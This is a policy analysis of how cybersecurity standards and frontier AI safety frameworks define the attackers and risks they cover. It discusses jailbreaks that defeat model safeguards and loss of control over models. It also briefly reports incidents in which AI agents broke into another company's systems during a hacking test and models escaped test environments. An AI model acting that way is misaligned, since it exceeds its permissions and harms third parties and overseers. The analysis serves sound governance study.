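A working group at ETSI drafts the texts. Its members come from industry, open-source communities, small businesses, academia, governments and regulators, according to an ETSI flyer (2025). The drafts then go to 41 member organisations across Europe, including national standards bodies, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Those bodies can collect comments in their own countries. Lithuania's, for example, scheduled its enquiry on ETSI's browser draft for 26 August to 27 October 2026. The national bodies, not the companies in the working group, cast the formal votes.

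The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. According to ETSI's template, if drafters link their clauses to the Act too vaguely, the Commission may be unable to judge whether the standard satisfies the law, and citation could be "significantly delayed" or impossible. The Commission can also remove a citation later, which ends the presumption of conformity.

The Commission's power to refuse a citation is a stronger check than governments have over a collaborative profile. A refusal denies the presumption of conformity to every maker in the EU, while a government that withholds an endorsement statement affects only its own purchases. But the Commission must judge the standard against the Act's essential requirements, which do not list particular attackers. It could easily reject a standard with no rules on updates, but would have a weaker basis for objecting that a standard understates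 the threat from state hackers.

The drafts needed more work before the Commission could rely on them. The antivirus threat table refers to two requirements that are not in the document, probably because somebody renamed them. One passage on the risks to antivirus software discusses "automated and connected vehicles".

### The dispute with the web's own standards body

The best-documented complaints came from three members of W3C's security group, Onofri, Corti and Lumini, whose *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* responded to an earlier browser draft. They objected that the review period was too short for the draft's length and complexity. They argued that other organisations already define how browsers keep websites apart, and that earlier coordination with them could have avoided much of the restructuring the draft now needed. They also wanted an explicit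 threat model and a clearer account of what was out of scope and why, and asked ETSI to consider how its rules for browser engines would affect open-source developers.

ETSI's August draft follows much of this advice. It takes its list of threats from W3C's threat model and drops a complicated system of tiers. It also notes that most browsers reuse one of a few engines, usually open-source, and makes the company that sells the finished browser responsible for compliance. This protects volunteer projects that sell nothing. A small company that repackages an engine has more work to do, because it may reuse the engine project's security evidence only for parts it has not changed, and only if the evidence matches the version it ships.

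A second attempt at cooperation went badly. W3C TAG's *Other Spec Review* (2026) documents how the consortium's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) handled a request to review the entire browser draft. TAG received the request on 16 June and had two to four weeks to comment, which members thought was too little time for such a long text. One member said the draft's authors had no experience with browsers and had chosen not to use W3C's definition of a user agent, the technical term for software that acts for a person on the web. By 30 July, a new version had replaced the one described as final on 22 July, after what a participant called "last minute churn".

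The group had its comments ready in September but could not post them on ETSI's website. It gave up in November and asked people involved in the drafting to pass the comments on. One member believed that politics outside the group had contributed to the lack of input, but gave no details.

In a notice on the April draft of *Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), ETSI says it consulted the public much earlier than is normal for standards. It published the working drafts online, and the person who requested the review encouraged comments and was reportedly disappointed not to get them in time. W3C was also slow. Even so, W3C, which defines much of how browsers work, failed to submit a comment after two months of trying. This suggests that smaller groups without contacts in Brussels would struggle too.

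### Legal duties instead of public purchasing

ETSI had 17 drafts in formal approval about 18 months after the Commission's request, a much faster pace than the USB community managed with one profile. Makers have a strong reason to help finish the standards because their legal duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and without a cited standard many will have to pay for outside assessments.

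The same pressure gives makers a reason to keep the standards easy to meet. A vendor that dislikes a collaborative profile can often ignore it and sell to other customers. A browser maker cannot ignore the Act, so it benefits from every threat the standards omit. National standards bodies and the Commission have to resist this on behalf of users while working to a deadline.

Expert buyers can demand more than the minimum, as they do with smart cards, but someone who downloads a free browser or buys antivirus software for a home computer has much less power to do so. Government endorsement was always unlikely to affect those products much, whereas the Act applies to them directly.

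## Misuse thresholds of frontier AI companies and what they have agreed

AI developers mostly write their own lists of threats, whereas browser makers subject to the Cyber Resilience Act will start from a list that no single company wrote. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what safeguards the results trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, published by companies ranging from Google DeepMind and Meta to the start-up Magic. METR found that the frameworks share the idea of a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

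*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) come closest to a shared scope. Both are from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members agree that a model needs closer attention once it could turn amateurs into serious attackers. They have not agreed how much help from a model is too much, and they say little about cyberattackers who are already skilled.

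### Whom the model helps and who attacks the safeguards

A misuse threshold concerns the people whose ability to do serious harm the model must not raise. The company asks whether the model, without safeguards, would help someone with a given level of skill do serious harm they otherwise could not. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company adds refusals, filters and monitoring, and claims that these will stop misuse. This safeguard claim concerns the people who try to defeat those measures, and their skills may be quite different. A student who could not make a dangerous pathogen unaided might be very good at jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, or might copy a jailbreak from a website.

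Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. One part of the score measures how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, and another measures how much skill with AI models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists thresholds, company plans and industry-wide recommendations in separate columns. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by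 using the product or by stealing the model itself. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

The threshold for new weapons involves much stronger attackers. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists in the field. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even attackers with this much money and staff would be unlikely to defeat reliably. For its own models, Anthropic plans only to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, covering the most likely routes to a new weapon.

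OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out three claims that the company could make about malicious users: the model refuses to help them and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches them before they do too much damage, and OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts. OpenAI wants at least one claim to cover each "plausible known" route to severe harm, which leaves out undiscovered routes. None of the claims specifies how skilled or well funded the attacker may be, whereas the USB and smart card profiles both set a grade of attacker that products must resist.

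OpenAI was more specific about its model GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious actors from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. This describes what attackers must not achieve but not who they are, so "malicious actors" could include both a teenager and a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, a big improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as AI systems that screen conversations, would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. The percentage alone does not show how much effort an attacker would need.

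Members of the Frontier Model Forum have compared safeguards as well as thresholds. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, along with their known limitations. The consensus in the two threshold papers covers whom the model helps, but not which attackers the safeguards must withstand.

### Biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum found that all six members' frameworks contain slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum cautioned that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further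 or add safeguards.

The table summarises the six companies' thresholds. Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy, OpenAI's from its April 2025 framework, and the rest from the Forum's May 2025 list.

| Company | Whose abilities | What they could do | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams | Make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential; develop new ones that could do as much damage as COVID-19 | No threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons |
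| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background; experts | Create known threats; develop highly dangerous new ones | For novices, counts only help beyond the tools of 2021; studies nuclear and radiological risks without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Cause a mass casualty event | The increase in ability must be "substantial" |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Complete complex chemical and biological work | For laboratory work, they must succeed consistently |
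| Microsoft | Everyone from low-skilled people to experts with PhDs | Develop and deliver known or new weapons | Help to an expert with a known weapon rates only "medium" |
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Counts only help beyond publicly available research and tools |

Some of these differences are only in wording. OpenAI calls somebody with a basic technical background a novice, while Microsoft calls somebody with a science education "medium-skilled". Both companies rate a model "high" if it gives that person meaningful help with a known weapon. Other differences matter more, such as Google DeepMind's reference to resources rather than skill. Its wording could cover a virologist working alone with little money, whom OpenAI would not count as a novice.

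The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used online resources from 2023 in the version the Forum examined, and its current threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compare their models with whatever is publicly available. The Forum explains that with a moving baseline, a new model may seem to add little because public tools have also improved, even though the total danger has grown. A moving baseline also lets a company's obligations shrink when others release more capable models. A fixed year avoids these problems but becomes less realistic over time.

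The members fully agreed only on measuring help to low-skilled people. Several also had thresholds for helping experts, and the Forum gave the example of a trained biologist who uses a model to design gene-editing experiments more efficiently and so creates a more dangerous pathogen. All the members qualified the amount of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they had not agreed what these words meant, and the Forum suggested that they try to agree.

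### The Forum's report on cyberattacks

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported the same problem with cyberattacks. It drew on discussions among its member firms, whereas the discussions on biology had also included academics and government participants.

The Forum found that members' frameworks typically include variations on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. An AI system crosses the second if it can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. The Forum treats autonomy separately because human attackers get tired and can do only so much at once, while an autonomous system could attack many targets continuously.

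The report includes a table of members' thresholds as of January 2026. The summary below replaces the Anthropic entry because Anthropic's current policy supersedes it.

| Company | Whose abilities | Harm or capability covered | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold | None | Cyberattacks are absent from the list of thresholds |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws; at the top level, new attacks on well-protected systems | The framework concerns only harm to thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars |
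| Google DeepMind | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add to expected harm "at severe scale" | "Sufficient" help is not defined |
| Meta | Not specified | Automated break-in to a well-protected company network; use of critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them; large-scale fraud | The fraud must cause widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft | Low- to medium-skilled people; at the top level, also well-resourced experts | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Help with basic phishing rates only "medium" |
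| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their use | Counts only help beyond publicly available research and tools |

The consensus on help to non-experts is hard to see in these entries. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill, and Amazon's attacker already understands hacking at undergraduate level. Members may address novices elsewhere in their frameworks or may have reached the consensus in discussion. They agree more clearly on the discovery of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This appears in some form in every member's original entry except Google DeepMind's.

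A threshold that does not specify an attacker can be broader than one that does. OpenAI's top level applies once a model can attack well-protected systems when given a general instruction, regardless of who gives it. Amazon's threshold depends on how much the model helps a moderately skilled person, so a model that helped only elite hackers might not cross it.

According to the Forum, members' frameworks generally have no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as hacking groups that work for governments. The Forum acknowledged that these attackers "may be most capable of enabling the greatest harm", but said members might worry about them less because they may gain less from the models at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Microsoft's top level is an exception because it covers help to a well-resourced expert.

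Several other terms in the shared thresholds remain undefined. Some members refer to targets with "state of the art" or "best practice" security, but the Forum found little agreement on what such security requires. It was also unclear whether small amounts of help to thousands of novices should count in the same way as a large amount of help to one attacker.

According to a note under the Forum's table, it shows only thresholds on which there is consensus. The consensus must be loose, because the table includes Meta's fraud threshold, which resembles no other member's entry. Because the table omits other thresholds, readers cannot use it to find out what else each company covers. Buyers have the same problem with certificates under exact conformance.

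The Forum also advised companies to write down the assumptions behind their threat models, including what tools and skills an attacker needs, which vulnerabilities are in scope and what the attacker intends. This is close to the security problem definition in a protection profile. But each company would write its own assumptions, and the Forum did not propose a common set.

Common thresholds also need comparable tests. The Forum listed nine public tests of hacking ability that members had cited, and only one member had cited seven of them. Companies that set the same kind of hacking exercise may still give their models different tools and instructions, which makes the results hard to compare. Drafting of a shared profile for operating systems also stalled over testing.

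### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy eleven days after the Forum published its report. The January entry covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. The policy now in force has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The changelog describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite and leaves the reasons to a separate announcement. One possible explanation is that the policy now concerns only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and few cyberattacks would be that severe.

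Anthropic still blocks many cyber requests in its products. It said that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which are AI systems that screen for dangerous requests, should block ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block legitimate but risky work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. They should allow secure coding and similar defensive work. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams without malware, although separate ones block some of the excluded uses. The product rules are more detailed than the old threshold, but Anthropic said they might change in response to feedback or experience, so it can revise them without changing the policy.

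OpenAI kept its cyber thresholds, and in September it put Astra in the top category, "Critical". Its April 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards a Critical model would need, but required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which still promised a revision.

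By then OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, following an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The framework affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI chose the safeguards while preparing the model for release and judged for itself whether they were good enough.

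OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California law and the EU's code of practice. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework's upper two tiers for biological and cyber misuse repeat the older capability thresholds almost word for word, although one would expect a lower limit on harm to lead to lower thresholds. OpenAI probably reused its existing thresholds instead of working out what capabilities a model would need to kill 50 people.

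*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Google DeepMind and Meta rows above therefore show what those companies had adopted by the Forum's dates and may not match their current frameworks. METR's comparison includes xAI's Risk Management Framework, but neither of the Forum's tables covers xAI.

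### If a competitor drops its safeguards

A company that adds strict safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer if attackers switch to the other company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for this situation.

Under its framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

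The requirement to remain more protective should prevent two companies following this rule from repeatedly undercutting each other. It offers less protection if a third company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, because almost anything is more protective than that. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to satisfy in this case, since attackers already have a dangerous model and another may add little risk. The requirement to announce the change publicly could then be the strongest restraint. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI justified the release by its stronger safeguards and did not rely on this rule.

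According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to carry out its own plan whatever its competitors do, but does not promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

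Anthropic tightens this position in some circumstances, mainly for models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. The second commitment will be hard to trigger, because a single secretive competitor could keep Anthropic from getting that evidence. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it needs.

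Anthropic may also justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and acknowledge when it thinks the total risk is high. These conditions are useful, but they govern how Anthropic makes the decision and don't set a minimum level of safeguards.

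A competitor's release can also weaken safeguards without anyone invoking such a rule. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. If many models could find a flaw, it preferred to let Fable find it too, so that defenders could fix it. This is sensible, because refusing would mostly hurt defenders, but it also means that the set of blocked requests shrinks whenever a competitor releases a better model.

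The draft jailbreak scale works in a similar way. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model reveal Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have counted as serious then, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. If the companies adopt it, they would have a common way to describe how badly a safeguard had failed, but each could still decide which failures to fix.

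### Convenient exclusions and honest disagreement

Every exclusion saves a company some work, so convenience alone doesn't show bad faith. It helps to check whether the reasons the company gives fit the exclusion.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons looks honest. It explains that it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need nuclear material and specialised equipment. Microsoft and Amazon did include nuclear weapons in the thresholds that the Forum listed in 2025, but they would presumably face the same difficulty in testing for them. The choice of baseline year also looks like a real disagreement, since the Forum described drawbacks on both sides.

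Fraud is harder to judge. Meta had a threshold for it, while Anthropic left most of it outside its cyber classifiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would cover it only if the losses were enormous. A company could reasonably treat scams as an ordinary product problem, separate from catastrophic risks, though victims would probably care more about whether the company had put someone in charge of the problem than about how it was categorized.

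The case that convenience shaped the scope is stronger for insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard for dangerous models had to resist. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. This argument is fair about likelihood but less convincing about consequences, because a company can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall a stolen model. In its current recommendations for models that automate research, Anthropic wants protection against malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO", so it takes the threat seriously at higher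 levels of capability.

The gaps that all or most of the companies share are more worrying than the differences between them. Because "significant" is undefined, each company is free to decide that its latest model has not crossed a threshold, though none gains an advantage over another. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out, which is a cautious use of that freedom. The Forum's consensus does not require other members to do the same. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board may reverse, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide. The Future of Life Institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

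The lack of thresholds for skilled attackers is another shared gap, and the reasons for it have become weaker. In February, the Forum could plausibly suggest that such attackers might gain little from AI at first. By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a user's computer once the browser opened a malicious file. Such an attack would clearly be useful to government hackers.

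## The EU code of practice and the White House accord

A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. Governments have also persuaded developers to sign common texts, including two since mid-2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, lists four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the law behind the code. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, is two pages long and voluntary. Neither document settles which attackers a company's safeguards must stop.

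### How the code came about

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to belong to this group. The Act gives little detail on how to assess these risks, so the code of practice supplies it. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with many other participants. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced ones.

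Vendors in an international technical community help write the protection profile. The Commission instead appointed chairs to write the EU code of practice, and everyone else commented. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, and model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

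The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Several requirements became looser along the way:

- The first draft listed six systemic risks. The final chapter lists four, without large-scale discrimination or the use of models to automate AI research.
- The chairs dropped the performance indicators that earlier drafts had attached to the commitments, and tightened the reporting requirements instead.
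- The March draft required companies to protect their models from theft at level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which roughly means stopping criminal gangs and insiders. The final chapter doesn't set a level.

It is hard to tell how far industry was responsible. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes that draft's changes to feedback from "stakeholders" in general. All three changes gave companies more freedom, as one would expect if developers had pushed for them. But the chairs could have had good reasons of their own, since a fixed indicator or security level may soon be out of date.

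### Four risks that no signatory can leave out

Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks:

- A model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- A model enables the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through deception or personalised persuasion, for instance.
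- People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

The entries on weapons and cyberattacks are broader than the Frontier Model Forum's consensus. They cover models that make attacks significantly easier for malicious people to attempt or that significantly increase the damage an attack can do. Help to a skilled government hacker could therefore count, although the Forum's members mostly have no threshold for it. The chapter does not define "significantly", and the Forum's members had not settled that question either.

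The list does prevent companies from making some exclusions. A signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four risks, and it can't substitute another kind of criterion. Anthropic's own policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic signed the code, so the framework it gives the Commission needs one. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks without a threshold, and it's less clear whether it must add one. The chapter groups these risks with chemical and biological ones, so a company might argue that tiers for part of the group are enough.

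Companies must also look for further systemic risks. The chapter gives them a procedure and a long list of examples, including harm to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. Each company then decides which of these its model could cause on a large enough scale. Mass fraud, for instance, is not one of the four compulsory risks, so one company could identify it as systemic while another treats it as an ordinary product problem, provided each can defend its reasoning to the Commission.

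### What each company writes for itself

| Subject | Same for every signatory | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess the four listed risks | Which further risks are systemic |
| Scenarios | Write scenarios for each risk | How many to write, in what detail and with which attackers |
| Acceptable risk | Set capability tiers and leave a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
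| Safeguards against misuse | Make them robust to attacks such as jailbreaking | How skilled and persistent an attacker they must withstand |
| Theft of the model | Plan for insiders and for outsiders who do not work for a state | How capable these attackers are, and whether to plan for states |

The scenarios matter most for the threat scope. Suppose one company describes a biology student who asks a chatbot for help, and another describes a trained virologist with a private laboratory and a budget for computing. Both scenarios are about biological weapons, but the companies' claims to have made the risk acceptable mean different things.

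A company's choice of scenario also affects its tests. The chapter requires testers to be at least as good at bringing out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario realistically would be. This requirement adds little if the scenario contains only amateurs. But companies must also use state-of-the-art testing methods and justify their scenarios to the Commission, which limits how much a scenario with weak attackers can lower testing standards.

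The chapter requires at least one tier to lie beyond what the model can already do, so that a company always has a further point at which it must reconsider. OpenAI has put GPT-6 Astra in "Critical", its highest cyber category, so on a plain reading of the chapter, OpenAI now has to define a higher one for the EU.

The chapter is vague about how skilled an attacker the safeguards must withstand. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning (training a model further, in this case to remove its refusals). A company must take account of how it releases the model, since anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it. But the chapter has no equivalent of the attack grades used for USB drives and smart cards. A safeguard that stops casual users but fails against a patient expert might be sufficient or not, depending on the company's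 scenario.

The rules on theft are more specific. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. It could still exclude more sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic did in May 2025. The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. That is reasonable, because a thief would gain little, but it makes the rules' scope depend on what other companies release.

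CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "a minimum standard of practice" that might influence expectations worldwide. The chapter mostly sets a minimum for how companies assess risk. In Common Criteria terms, it resembles a set of essential security requirements that has not yet led to a shared profile, and each company writes its own security target directly from the plain-language document.

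### Who checks, and who signed

A signatory must adopt a framework that describes in general terms how it will keep systemic risks acceptable, as the law firm Kennedys explains. Before releasing a model, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The law firm BCLP notes that companies must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

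Independent outside evaluators must normally also test the model. A company can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators, much as a vendor chooses its laboratory, but a public authority receives the results. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information. Buyers can find the exclusions in a protection profile because the full document is public, whereas the scenarios that contain a company's exclusions under the code might be visible only to the AI Office.

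The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

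These powers could make up for some of the chapter's vagueness, because the Commission can tell a company that its scenarios are too easy. But it would probably do so confidentially, one company at a time. A shared threat scope would emerge only if the Commission published its decisions or applied the same unwritten list to every company.

Signing the code is optional, but a company that stays out must show in some other way that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, unlike compliance with a cited harmonised standard, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The table compares the companies on the Commission's August 2025 list with those that signed the American accord a year later.

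| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Not among the signatories |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |

In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company had refused to sign because the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the code is much more detailed than the Act, but the code was meant to supply that detail. Meta's refusal also shows a limit of the code as a common scope. The Commission can still require Meta to deal with systemic risks, but Meta has not committed to addressing the code's four risks or following its procedure.

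### Six companies and two pages

The American accord came out of a much smaller group. Trump and the executives signed it on 29 September 2026, the day of a closed-door lunch at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

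- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor. Mascellino does not mention nuclear weapons or mass manipulation, both of which the EU code requires companies to cover. Mascellino also does not mention any description of the attackers, and the accord, at two pages, would have little room for one.

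Companies must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This requirement responds to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments. It is less clear whether the requirement covers misuse. If a model breaks into a hospital's network on a criminal's instructions, the criminal intended the result but the developer did not. A company could therefore read the quoted wording as covering only models that act on their own.

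The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on several with the government's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

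All six companies therefore have the same organisational structure and deadlines, but the word "internal" suggests that each will write its own standards. One company's minimum standard could require safeguards that stop organised criminals, while another's could require only that somebody read the warnings from an automated filter. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a shared misuse scope, and most of the companies already compare thresholds at the Frontier Model Forum. But the commitments as reported do not include evaluators, users or other governments in the meetings, whereas all of them can join the community behind a collaborative profile.

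The government has no formal way to reject the result. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might be able to treat a broken public promise as an offence. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

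### How an auditor's scope can shrink

The accord's main outside check on a company is an external auditor that the company itself hires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this leaves a large gap because the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could agree a narrow scope with its auditor that excludes the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could also meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

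Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would presumably gain business if the accord required accreditation, but the argument about scope does not depend on that. Buyers of Windows 2000 faced the same problem, though they could at least read a published profile and security target. In Mascellino's account of the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Desai wants audit reports to state their scope and limits clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to understand what the auditor examined. That would help if companies published the reports.

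An auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and the answer depends on what the company designed them to do. If a company designs a filter to stop amateurs and the filter stops them, even an honest and thorough auditor could accurately report that it works while experts continued to get through.

The December timetable adds another difficulty, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit against. A Common Criteria laboratory starts with a security target that fixes the claim to be evaluated. An AI auditor hired in December may find that its client is still deciding what to claim, and the client may ask it for advice. Desai warns about this situation, in which a firm assesses controls it helped to design.

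### Exclusions in California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets some of the scope by statute. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

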